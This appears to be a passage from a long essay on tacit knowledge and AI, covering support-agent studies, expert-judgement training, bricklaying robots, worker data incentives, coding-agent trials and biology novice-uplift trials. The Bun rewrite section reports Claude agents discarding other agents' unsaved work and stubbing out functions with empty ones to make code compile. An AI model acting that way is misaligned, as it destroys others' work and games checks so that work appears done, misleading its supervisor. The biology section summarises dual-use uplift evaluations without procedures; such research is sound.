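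The tool reached most of its users in late 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers had to teach everyone in small groups, so agents on the same team got access at different times. This let the economists compare how each agent's work changed after getting the tool with how work changed among agents who did not yet have it. On average, the tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the result, but an estimate based on when each team started was at least as large. A pilot with about 50 workers showed a similar effect.

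New agents gained the most from the tool. Agents started at about 1.8 resolved issues an hour. Those without the tool took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5, while those who had it from their first day reached that rate in two months and passed 3 after five months. On several measures, agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

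The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth saw no significant change in their rate, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' ratings fell slightly. Agents with more than a year in the job also gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best agents were getting advice drawn from their own habits, and that it may have distracted them or tempted them to accept a quick answer instead of writing a better one.

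### Did the tool really pass on skill?

One would expect that pattern if the tool spread the habits of the best agents, but the pattern could also have other causes. The tool gave agents two things that are not tacit knowledge: fluent English, which helped the agents in the Philippines most, and links to existing documents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned each agent's messages into vectors and measured how similar weak and strong agents' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the tool, the similarity stayed at 0.55. With the tool, it rose to 0.61, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The rise is about half a standard deviation, but the economists call it "only suggestive" because a change in what customers asked about could also alter the text.

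Software failures provided a better test of whether agents had learned from the tool or only copied its suggestions. When the tool stopped working for minutes or hours, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it. People who had only been copying would have slowed down again. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the tool for three months than for those who had used it for one, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

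Agents also gained the most on moderately uncommon problems, where chats became 14% shorter. Chats became about 10% shorter on the most common problems, which even beginners know how to handle, and 11% shorter on the rarest. The tool made no suggestion when the training chats contained too little on a subject.

Agents at the American firm followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Agents of all skill levels followed them about equally often, and more often as time went on. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which the weakest fifth of support agents followed 39% of an AI system's suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%.

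The next version of the tool learns from the best agents' chats, so if those agents start sending its suggestions instead of their own answers, the firm will record fewer new solutions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline during their study, but the firm's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable. They warn that the tool might spread outdated practices in a business that changes faster.

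The study shows that a model far weaker than today's could learn enough from old chats to cut a beginner's learning time by about two-thirds. It measured people using the model, so it does not show how well the model would have done alone. The agents' work was also unusually easy to record, since all of it took place in typed messages and the firm already kept track of the results.

### What investors want to read

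Most office work leaves poorer records. An investor who skims a hundred articles and reads four of them leaves no note about the other 96. In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), staff at Bridgewater Associates, a large investment firm, reported trying to teach a model this judgement. Thinking Machines sells the training service they used.

The study uses six tasks that the firm's investors find trivial. Three concern relevance, such as whether an article matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank's document hints at the next change in interest rates. The other three involve finding where the standard text in a document or email begins or ends. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the investors' own.

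| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General models with a plain description of each task | about 50% |
| Best general model with instructions written by experts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after a first, simple round of training | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final training method | 84.7% |

O'Connor's Financial Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* compares the general models' 50% accuracy with the trained model's 85% and reports that better prompts did not help. According to Bridgewater, however, written instructions raised the general models' accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s, and the best model's to 78.2%. Training on the investors' judgements added another 6.5 percentage points, cutting mistakes by 30%. So most of the improvement came from knowledge the experts could put into words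 when asked.

The experts knew, but had not thought to mention, that a small company's stock market debut is financial news that doesn't interest an investor who studies whole economies. Collins would call this relational knowledge. General models did better when the instructions let them sort articles into three groups: irrelevant, relevant but uninteresting, and relevant and interesting.

Bridgewater first bought labels from people who were not investors, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. The team then trained a model on those labels and sent the firm's experts only the cases where the model's answers still disagreed with them. The experts corrected the labels in those cases. This method would miss any mistake the model had learned to copy, because the model's answer would match the wrong label.

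Examples alone were not enough either, because the simple round of training produced a worse model than good instructions did. The final version depended on several technical choices, and omitting any one of the main ones lowered performance by 3 to 12 points.

The figures come from two companies with an interest in the result, and no one else has checked them. Bridgewater also reported that GPT-5.4 was only marginally better at these tasks than GPT-5.2. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the remaining gap may already be smaller.

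### Hands, bricks and car parts

In physical work, the finished product may not show how someone made it. La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* describes how Monumental, a Dutch company that builds bricklaying robots, began by interviewing bricklayers, who gave answers such as "I've always done it like this." The company then studied hours of video and noticed that a bricklayer's hand vibrates slightly as it presses a brick into the mortar. The vibration helps the mortar enter the pores of the brick, which strengthens the bond, so Monumental made its robots do the same.

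The newspaper points out that a model could study thousands of finished walls without discovering this movement. The short lead in the TEA laser was a similar gap, but here a camera could record the missing detail. Once the engineers noticed the movement, they could explain it in a sentence, without anyone training for years as a bricklayer. There is no published measurement of how much the vibration improved the robots' walls.

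Researchers in Canada put motion sensors on expert bricklayers and found that they used previously unidentified techniques that reduced the load on their joints, according to the University of Waterloo's *Researchers using AI to learn from expert bricklayers* (2017). The university planned to teach these techniques to apprentices.

Records do not help with cases they leave out. In Wessling (2026), *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, Monumental's founder, Salar al Khafaji, recalls learning a couple of weeks before an early job that the bricks would be pitch black. The company's vision software could not recognise them because it had been trained mostly on red and lighter bricks, so the team collected new pictures and retrained the software. A human bricklayer would probably not have needed practice with black bricks, so this was a weakness of the software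 rather than a missing skill. A model with broader experience of objects might have avoided it.

Ford's problem was that it gave its AI tools the wrong records. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car, according to Quartz (2026). Design requirements specify what a part must be like, but they omit most of what an engineer learns from years of seeing parts meet the requirements and fail anyway. Many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before anyone used that knowledge.

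Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They trained younger staff, led troubleshooting sessions and rebuilt the AI tools to catch defects before parts reached the assembly line. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's new-car quality survey, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. The ranking does not show how much of the improvement came from the tools, because the engineers also fixed problems themselves. O'Connor sees the episode as machines learning from people, while many others saw it as a victory of people over machines, and both could be right.

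### Recording the staff

These examples make records of skilled work valuable, so companies have begun to collect them on purpose. In April 2026, Meta told its staff that it was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work programs and websites, along with occasional screenshots. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that models need real examples of how people use computers, such as navigating drop-down menus.

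The internet has many manuals but very few recordings of people at work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described in a memo a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta said it would not use its recordings of employees to assess their performance, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), but employees were still uneasy.

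Keystrokes show what a person did but not why. A recording may show an employee opening a customer's file, pausing and deleting a sentence, but not the phone call last year that gave them the reason. La Nación suggests that companies can capture some of this knowledge by asking experts to grade a model's work, since people can often recognise a poor design or a weak research project without being able to define one. Bridgewater's investors did a version of this when they corrected labels.

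Many employers already hold suitable records. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers. Three-quarters of American firms collected data through this monitoring, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out.

### Why workers might hold back

O'Connor argues that the new methods differ from the time studies of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early twentieth century. Taylor wanted to codify what workers knew, and he could observe them without their help. She thinks training a specialised AI system needs workers' cooperation, which gives experienced workers more bargaining power. That seems right for Ford and Bridgewater, where experts had to correct the machine, but it fits the support agents less well, since their employer already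 had the chats.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers would share their data if they understood what it was for. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the later version of the study, from March 2026, which had 971 participants from the survey website Prolific. A random half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of what workers do, including their survey answers. The others watched an equivalent video that left this out. The researchers then offered each person $10 for the right to use their past survey data. Of those told about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

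The difference is large, but the setting makes a large difference likely. People on Prolific earn money by answering surveys, and in the earlier draft the researchers told them that the data might train an AI system to answer surveys instead. Few jobs have such a direct link between recording the work and being replaced. Most people who saw the warning still took the money.

The earlier draft, with 1,039 participants, also covered ordinary work. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their firm's documents and training didn't cover. Those who had seen the warning said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than actually turning down $10.

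Cullen and colleagues explain the reluctance with a model of one firm and several workers over two periods. The firm cannot see how much a worker knows, so it can't make her wage depend on how much she reveals. Whatever she reveals in the first period trains an AI system, which the firm can use in the second period if it fails to agree a wage with her. In a simple version with one worker, her second wage is

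w = β(y − a)

where y is what she produces, a is what the firm could produce without her by using the AI, and β is the share of the difference that she can bargain for.

Suppose that she produces $100 a day and β is one half. Without AI, she earns $50. If she reveals everything and the AI can produce $60 without her, her wage falls to $20. If she hides half of what she knows and the AI can produce only $30, she earns $35. Her first wage is already fixed, so she is better off hiding what she knows unless that takes a lot of effort. The laser laboratories that competed for grants behaved similarly when they answered only the questions that visitors asked.

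The worker then produces less in the first period, and the AI learns less. Cullen and colleagues show that the firm's losses from these two effects can exceed everything the AI adds. In that case, both sides would do better if the firm could make a binding promise not to train on its workers' data.

About 70% of the workers who saw the warning wanted the right to sell their own data. In the model, that right ends the hiding but can leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist. If two workers have the same skill, the firm needs data from only one of them, so neither can charge much, and a sale by one weakens the other's bargaining position. If the workers own the data together, the firm gets either all of it or none, so they can bargain for a share of the gain. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers, which could make joint bargaining much harder in practice.

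The same reasoning suggests that experts who withhold a common skill will rarely keep it from AI for long, since one willing expert may be enough. Withholding should work better for local knowledge. If only one account manager knows what a particular client dislikes, nobody else can sell that information.

### Not worth writing down, or impossible to write?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that economists were calling far too much knowledge tacit. They said a lot of it is unwritten only because writing it down costs more than it is worth. They added that when the members of a group all learned the same manual years ago and no longer need to look at it, an outsider may think they work by instinct and never had a manual.

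Their argument amounts to comparing two quantities. If it costs F to write the knowledge down, and each of N newcomers then saves b, writing is worthwhile when

Nb > F

If documenting a job costs a firm $50,000 and saves it $2,000 per newcomer, the firm should do it only if it expects more than 25 newcomers. If the job changes every year, the firm may never hire that many before the documentation is out of date, in which case the knowledge stays in people's heads even though it could have been written down.

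Other economists replied in the same journal. In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall (2002) argued that writing captures facts much better than know-how, and that written knowledge is usually useful only when combined with unwritten knowledge. In *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge, which half?*, Paul Nightingale (2003) went further, arguing that people can follow written instructions only because they already have abilities that no instruction supplies, so some knowledge cannot be written down at all. This is close to Polanyi's example of the driving manual.

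The cases in this section give Cowan, David and Foray considerable support. The soybean rules, the bricklayer's vibration and much of what Bridgewater's investors knew could all be put into words once somebody had looked hard enough. But at Bridgewater, training on examples beat the best instructions that the experts and an automatic method produced. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall would expect this result, though it does not prove that nobody could have written better instructions.

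For an AI company, the cost of obtaining the knowledge may matter more than whether it can be put into words. Recording software lowers F, and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so N can be very large. According to Rutgers University, AI laboratories now buy demonstrations of white-collar work in law, medicine and the sciences from firms that hire experts by the hour. A demonstration that would once have taught one apprentice can now help train a model that millions of people use, so it can be worth buying even at a specialist's hourly rate.

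## Unwritten rules in software projects

An AI agent that writes software can learn by trying things as well as by studying other people's work. It can run its code at once, and many projects come with automatic tests, small programs that run part of the code on a known input and check the result. A failed attempt usually takes minutes and a little computing, so τ in the learning-time formula is tiny. An agent that joins an established project can also read all of its code. Most of what it still lacks is knowledge of the project's conventions, which are the things its developers expect of new code but have never put into a document or a test.

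### Slower with AI on familiar code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

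Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour.

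The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Allowing AI increased task time by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At 19%, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate corrects for this.

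The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

### Did unwritten knowledge cause the delay?

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the AI tools lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge of the code. The others were too much faith in AI, the developers' long experience, the size of the projects and the tools' unreliability.

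The evidence about undocumented knowledge comes from what developers said. One said that AI often behaved like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong place. Another said that developers know what data the code will receive in use, so they know to keep a particular line to handle an odd case involving older versions. He found this knowledge very hard to convey to the model.

AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated themselves experienced and on tasks they could do without looking anything up, which gives some indirect support to the tacit-knowledge explanation. But an expert who already knows how to fix a bug has little to gain from any assistant, even if everything she knows is written down. The ratings also cover only the later tasks, and the researchers warn that the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups.

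Some findings suggest that the tools were simply weak. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on AI attempts before deleting them all and doing the work himself. In another, preliminary test, AI agents working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Projects commonly write such rules down, and software can check many of them, so the agents were also missing rules they could have read.

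Sometimes the AI supplied knowledge the developer lacked. One developer learned from it about a useful function in his own project, and another thought it had saved him three hours on an unfamiliar tool.

The trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed these developers down, but much weaker evidence that unwritten knowledge was the reason, because the researchers did not vary how much the AI knew about a project. The developers were also wrong about whether AI had helped them, so they may be wrong about why it slowed them down.

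### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects. As before, the developers listed their tasks and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
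|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not show that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the estimates suggest, because the developers who expected most from AI were avoiding the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

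METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and a design in which each person works either always with AI or always without it.

Still, the returning developers' result changed a lot in under a year. Their projects' unwritten rules had probably not become much better documented in that time, so if the change is real, weak tools caused some of the original delay. But the developers had also had longer to learn how to use AI, and only ten of them returned.

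### Two rules that nobody wrote down

METR timed people who already knew their projects and could correct the AI. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to write code for an unfamiliar project by themselves. They used KoCo-Bench, a set of tasks from 25 real projects in specialised areas of AI software. An agent solves a task only if its code passes all of the benchmark's hidden tests.

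OpenHands, an open-source agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues then gave it the source code of every function that the correct solution used, which raised the success rate by about a fifth. They also had the agent explore the project and summarise those functions, but adding the summaries raised the rate by only about one more percentage point.

In one failed task, an agent had to write a function that sets up a question-answering system. Such a system converts each passage in its documents into a list of numbers, does the same for each question, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This project's code puts each question into a template of standard wording before converting it. The new function had to put every passage into the same template, or the two sets of numbers would not match properly. The agent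 missed this and converted the passages without the template.

The function also had to register its connection to a language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the program look for it there. The agent did not do this, so those parts silently switched to a default model.

The agent's code ran without error messages but failed every test. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it never looked for either rule or suspected that anything was missing.

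Jiang and colleagues call this tacit knowledge because no line of the project states either rule. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote talk to software engineers, distinguishes tacit context from implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information. By that standard the template rule is implicit, because the template is in the code for questions, and a reader who wondered how questions and passages come to match could have worked the rule out. The agent missed the rule because nothing prompted it to ask, just as visitors to the laser laboratories did not know which questions would have helped them.

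A task fails if the agent breaks even one such rule. If a task depends on m unwritten rules and the agent gets each of them right with probability q, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability

qᵐ

If an agent must follow three rules and its chance q of getting each one right is 0.7, it succeeds 34% of the time. Raising q to 0.85, which halves the mistakes on each rule, increases its success rate to 61%. So an agent that infers most of a project's conventions can still fail most of its tasks, and a modest improvement in inferring them can help a lot.

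### Practice with an answer key

Jiang and colleagues' PRAXIS system has the agent practise on the project before doing any real work. It picks existing functions, favouring those that contain the project's own rules or connect to many others. It deletes the body of each function and has the agent rewrite it from a description. Then it runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the outputs differ. The agent gets up to three rounds of corrections, and if it still fails, the system shows it the original code.

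After each session the agent writes short notes, each with a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score. PRAXIS attaches the notes to the function they came from and, where relevant, to connected functions. When the agent later opens or edits one of those functions, the notes appear alongside the code, so the agent does not have to identify which notes it needs. The practice functions were different from the ones in the benchmark tasks.

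| Agent and model | Tasks solved without PRAXIS | Tasks solved with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |

The best rival system, also running DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 27.5%. If the benchmark has 131 tasks, as the percentages suggest, PRAXIS solved 42 of them with that model, the best rival 36 and plain OpenHands 25. A lead of six tasks is not large. The most impressive gain, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, starts from an oddly low score for a strong model, which may mean that the model and the agent software worked badly together. On another benchmark of bugs in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the success rate only from 27.2% to 31.2%.

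Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent has to practise because it cannot recover this knowledge by reading the code, but their results only partly support this. When they removed the practice and had the system take its notes from the source code, the agent still solved 27.5% of the tasks, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. How the agent received the notes also mattered, since its success rate fell to 28.2% when it had to retrieve them by an ordinary search.

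Practising on one function was enough to beat plain OpenHands, and the success rate kept rising as the number of functions increased to ten, the most the researchers tried. The practice sessions are independent, so a company could run them all at once. Two engineers who checked 75 of the notes rated them 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness. About a third of those notes recorded the project's own business rules, such as how it calculates a score.

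The method works only where somebody has already written correct code for the agent to compare its own with. Even then, the agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 failed two-thirds of its tasks, and the experiment does not show how many of those failures came from unwritten rules that the practice had missed.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, had a much larger answer key. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

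The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once and Sumner supervising. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's model, and he used a version that was not yet public.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then read the code to work out how long the memory for every field in every data structure had to last. Bun's developers had previously handled much of this by paying close attention. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

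Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. None of the new code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents used these errors as a task list, since each one identified a fault and its location.

Bun's tests were the most important check. They are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once everything passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

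The new Bun works outside the company's own tests. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. But eight weeks after the merge, Sumner was still offering the new Bun only as a preview, and it had been through 11 rounds of security review.

### What the tests missed

The agents still broke rules that a human colleague would have taken for granted. Several copies of Claude were working in the same folder when one ran a command that put aside all their unsaved work, and another discarded it. Sumner had to forbid such commands. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. The code compiled, but Sumner objected to the workaround and told the reviewing agents to reject any that needed a long comment to justify it.

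The tests also missed 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Bun's Zig code contained a check that also added a file to a list. Rust's nearest equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added, and a feature for web developers stopped working in some cases. In another case, the new Bun crashed on text with an odd number of bytes, where the old one had ignored the last byte.

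In each case the old code contained the right behaviour, but no test checked for it. Nineteen faults are few for a translation of this size, though users may report more. The old program and its tests replaced nearly all of the unwritten knowledge the agents needed.

Sumner supplied some of the rest. He had written the first version of Bun himself over a year, and during the translation he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The case shows how fast agents can work for someone who knows the project, but not how they would do under a supervisor as new to it as they were.

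### Requirements without a test

A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the new program only has to do what the old one did. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so someone has to decide what it should do and write that down before a test can check it.

In METR's trials, another developer usually reviewed the finished code before it went into the project. A reviewer can catch a broken convention that no test covers, but an agent that relies on reviewers may wait hours for feedback that a test would have given in seconds. In the first trial, work done with AI took about as long to fix after review as work done without it. The developers had probably already corrected the AI's code themselves, since 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to it.

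Sometimes nobody on the project knows the rule. Shaw retells an account by an engineer named Binns, whose software measured wafers in a chip factory and collected some data meant only for its own use. When he changed what it collected, other teams complained, because they depended on the data and had never told him. Even correcting an error could cause trouble if other teams had found the error and were adjusting for it. An agent could not have learned this from Binns's code alone and, like Hayek's shipper, would have had to find out whom to ask.

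Shaw also reports that several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to work out the design of existing programs. The AI mostly succeeded in finding the parts of a program and how they connected, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. Shaw thinks those ideas matter much more than the structure for judging whether a system suits its purpose, and that they often survive only as oral history within the project. She mentions a tool meant to reconstruct them from a team's notes and conversations, but it needs access to all of the team's internal discussions.

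*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in education, health care and finance projects, that people had to draw out and write down unstated professional rules before an AI system could apply them. In software, developers can turn many such rules into tests that every agent later joining the project can use. But a test records what the code must do and rarely why, so before changing that behaviour, an agent still has to find out whether anybody needs it.

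## Beginners with chatbots in a biology laboratory

An AI agent can often test its own code within minutes, but a beginner at a laboratory bench may wait days to find out that something has gone wrong, and may never find out what. Some security experts have found this reassuring, because if experimental biology depends on skills that books can't teach, people who want to misuse it can't learn it just by reading.

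Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who have studied past biological weapons programmes, made the best-known case for this view. They argued that the need for tacit skill, and the difficulty of building an organisation that shares it, held back even programmes with money and trained staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, and they list the elements of success in such projects that a language model could put into words. They also asked three models from 2024 for guidance on a sensitive procedure and judged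 the answers accurate.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, but not how often, because nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. The accurate answers don't settle the dispute either, because Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claim that people fail even with good instructions. Testing that claim requires putting people in a laboratory.

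### Better than experts on paper

By 2025, language models were beating specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, people with doctorates averaged 38% on AISI's own open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%.

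Models also helped beginners with written work. When AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory plan, those with an LLM had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one in five people could write a feasible plan with only the internet, a little over half could do so with an LLM.

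*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain on eight computer-based tests. "Uplift" is the field's word for how much AI improves what a person can do. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 with some programming experience did the longer computing tasks. Beginners with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. But the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the beginners were evidently not getting everything the models could provide.

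A written question is also easier to deal with than a problem at the bench, because its writer has already noticed that something is wrong and picked out the relevant details. A beginner looking at a cloudy tube may not know that it should be clear.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether LLMs help beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the randomized controlled trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

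The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the web and 77 to use the web plus any current LLM from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, without the companies' usual safety filters. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the web-only group. Neither group could message other people for advice. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the assignment, so that the groups started equally familiar with them.

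Participants first practised handling small quantities accurately. Three core tasks followed, which together modelled a procedure with both useful and dangerous applications but used only low-risk materials. In the upkeep task, participants had to keep a sample healthy through several rounds. In the assembly task, they had to choose the right parts from a list and join them without errors. In the production task, they had to make enough of a final product. A separate measuring task came late in the study.

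The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, chose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, as reported by Hong and colleagues and in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

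| Task | Web and LLMs | Web only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling exercise | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Upkeep (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The P value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the LLM group if LLMs made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05, and none of these is. The researchers had chosen in advance to use completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with LLMs and five without completed all three.

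The upkeep task is the best evidence that the models helped. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the web group (P = 0.025). That result passes the usual threshold for significance, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and testing five tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance.

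People with LLMs also succeeded at upkeep about six days sooner on average, over a period of about 53 days. Half of them had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the web group. The median number of attempts was three with LLMs and four without, and on the handling exercise it was five with LLMs and eight without. In the learning-time formula, the models seem to have lowered n, the number of trials. They could do little to lower τ, the time per trial, because an attempt at some of these tasks takes days however good the advice is.

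Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep a sample uncontaminated and judge by eye whether it is healthy. More than half of the beginners in the web group learned to do this in eight weeks from websites, videos and their own mistakes. Hong and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that the task would be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

### Who succeeded

The researchers also gave 127 of the participants a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at upkeep. Earlier biology experience made no detectable difference.

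This small piece of direct evidence suggests that being good at puzzles helps people in a new field, even with manual work that is supposed to depend on practice. But the trial excluded anyone with much experience, so it could not show how much a year in a laboratory helps. Participants also took the reasoning test at the end of the study, so persistence may explain part of the result, since a person who keeps going through eight weeks of failed experiments may also try harder on a test.

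LLM access did not visibly replace reasoning ability. Reasoning ability was about as strongly related to performance in the LLM group as in the web group, though the estimate for each group is rough.

### What nine completions can show

The trial had little power to detect an effect on the full sequence because so few people finished it. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. They calculated that, with the actual rate of 6.6% in the web group, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%. If two more people with LLMs had finished, their group would have had a higher completion rate than the web group.

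Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the web group and 27% of the LLM group would finish. The result surprised most of them, and METR says several lowered their estimates of the risk from AI. Their predicted completion rates were clearly wrong, but the trial does not rule out the ratio they implied, with the LLM group finishing at 2.25 times the web group's rate. The trial's estimate of that ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

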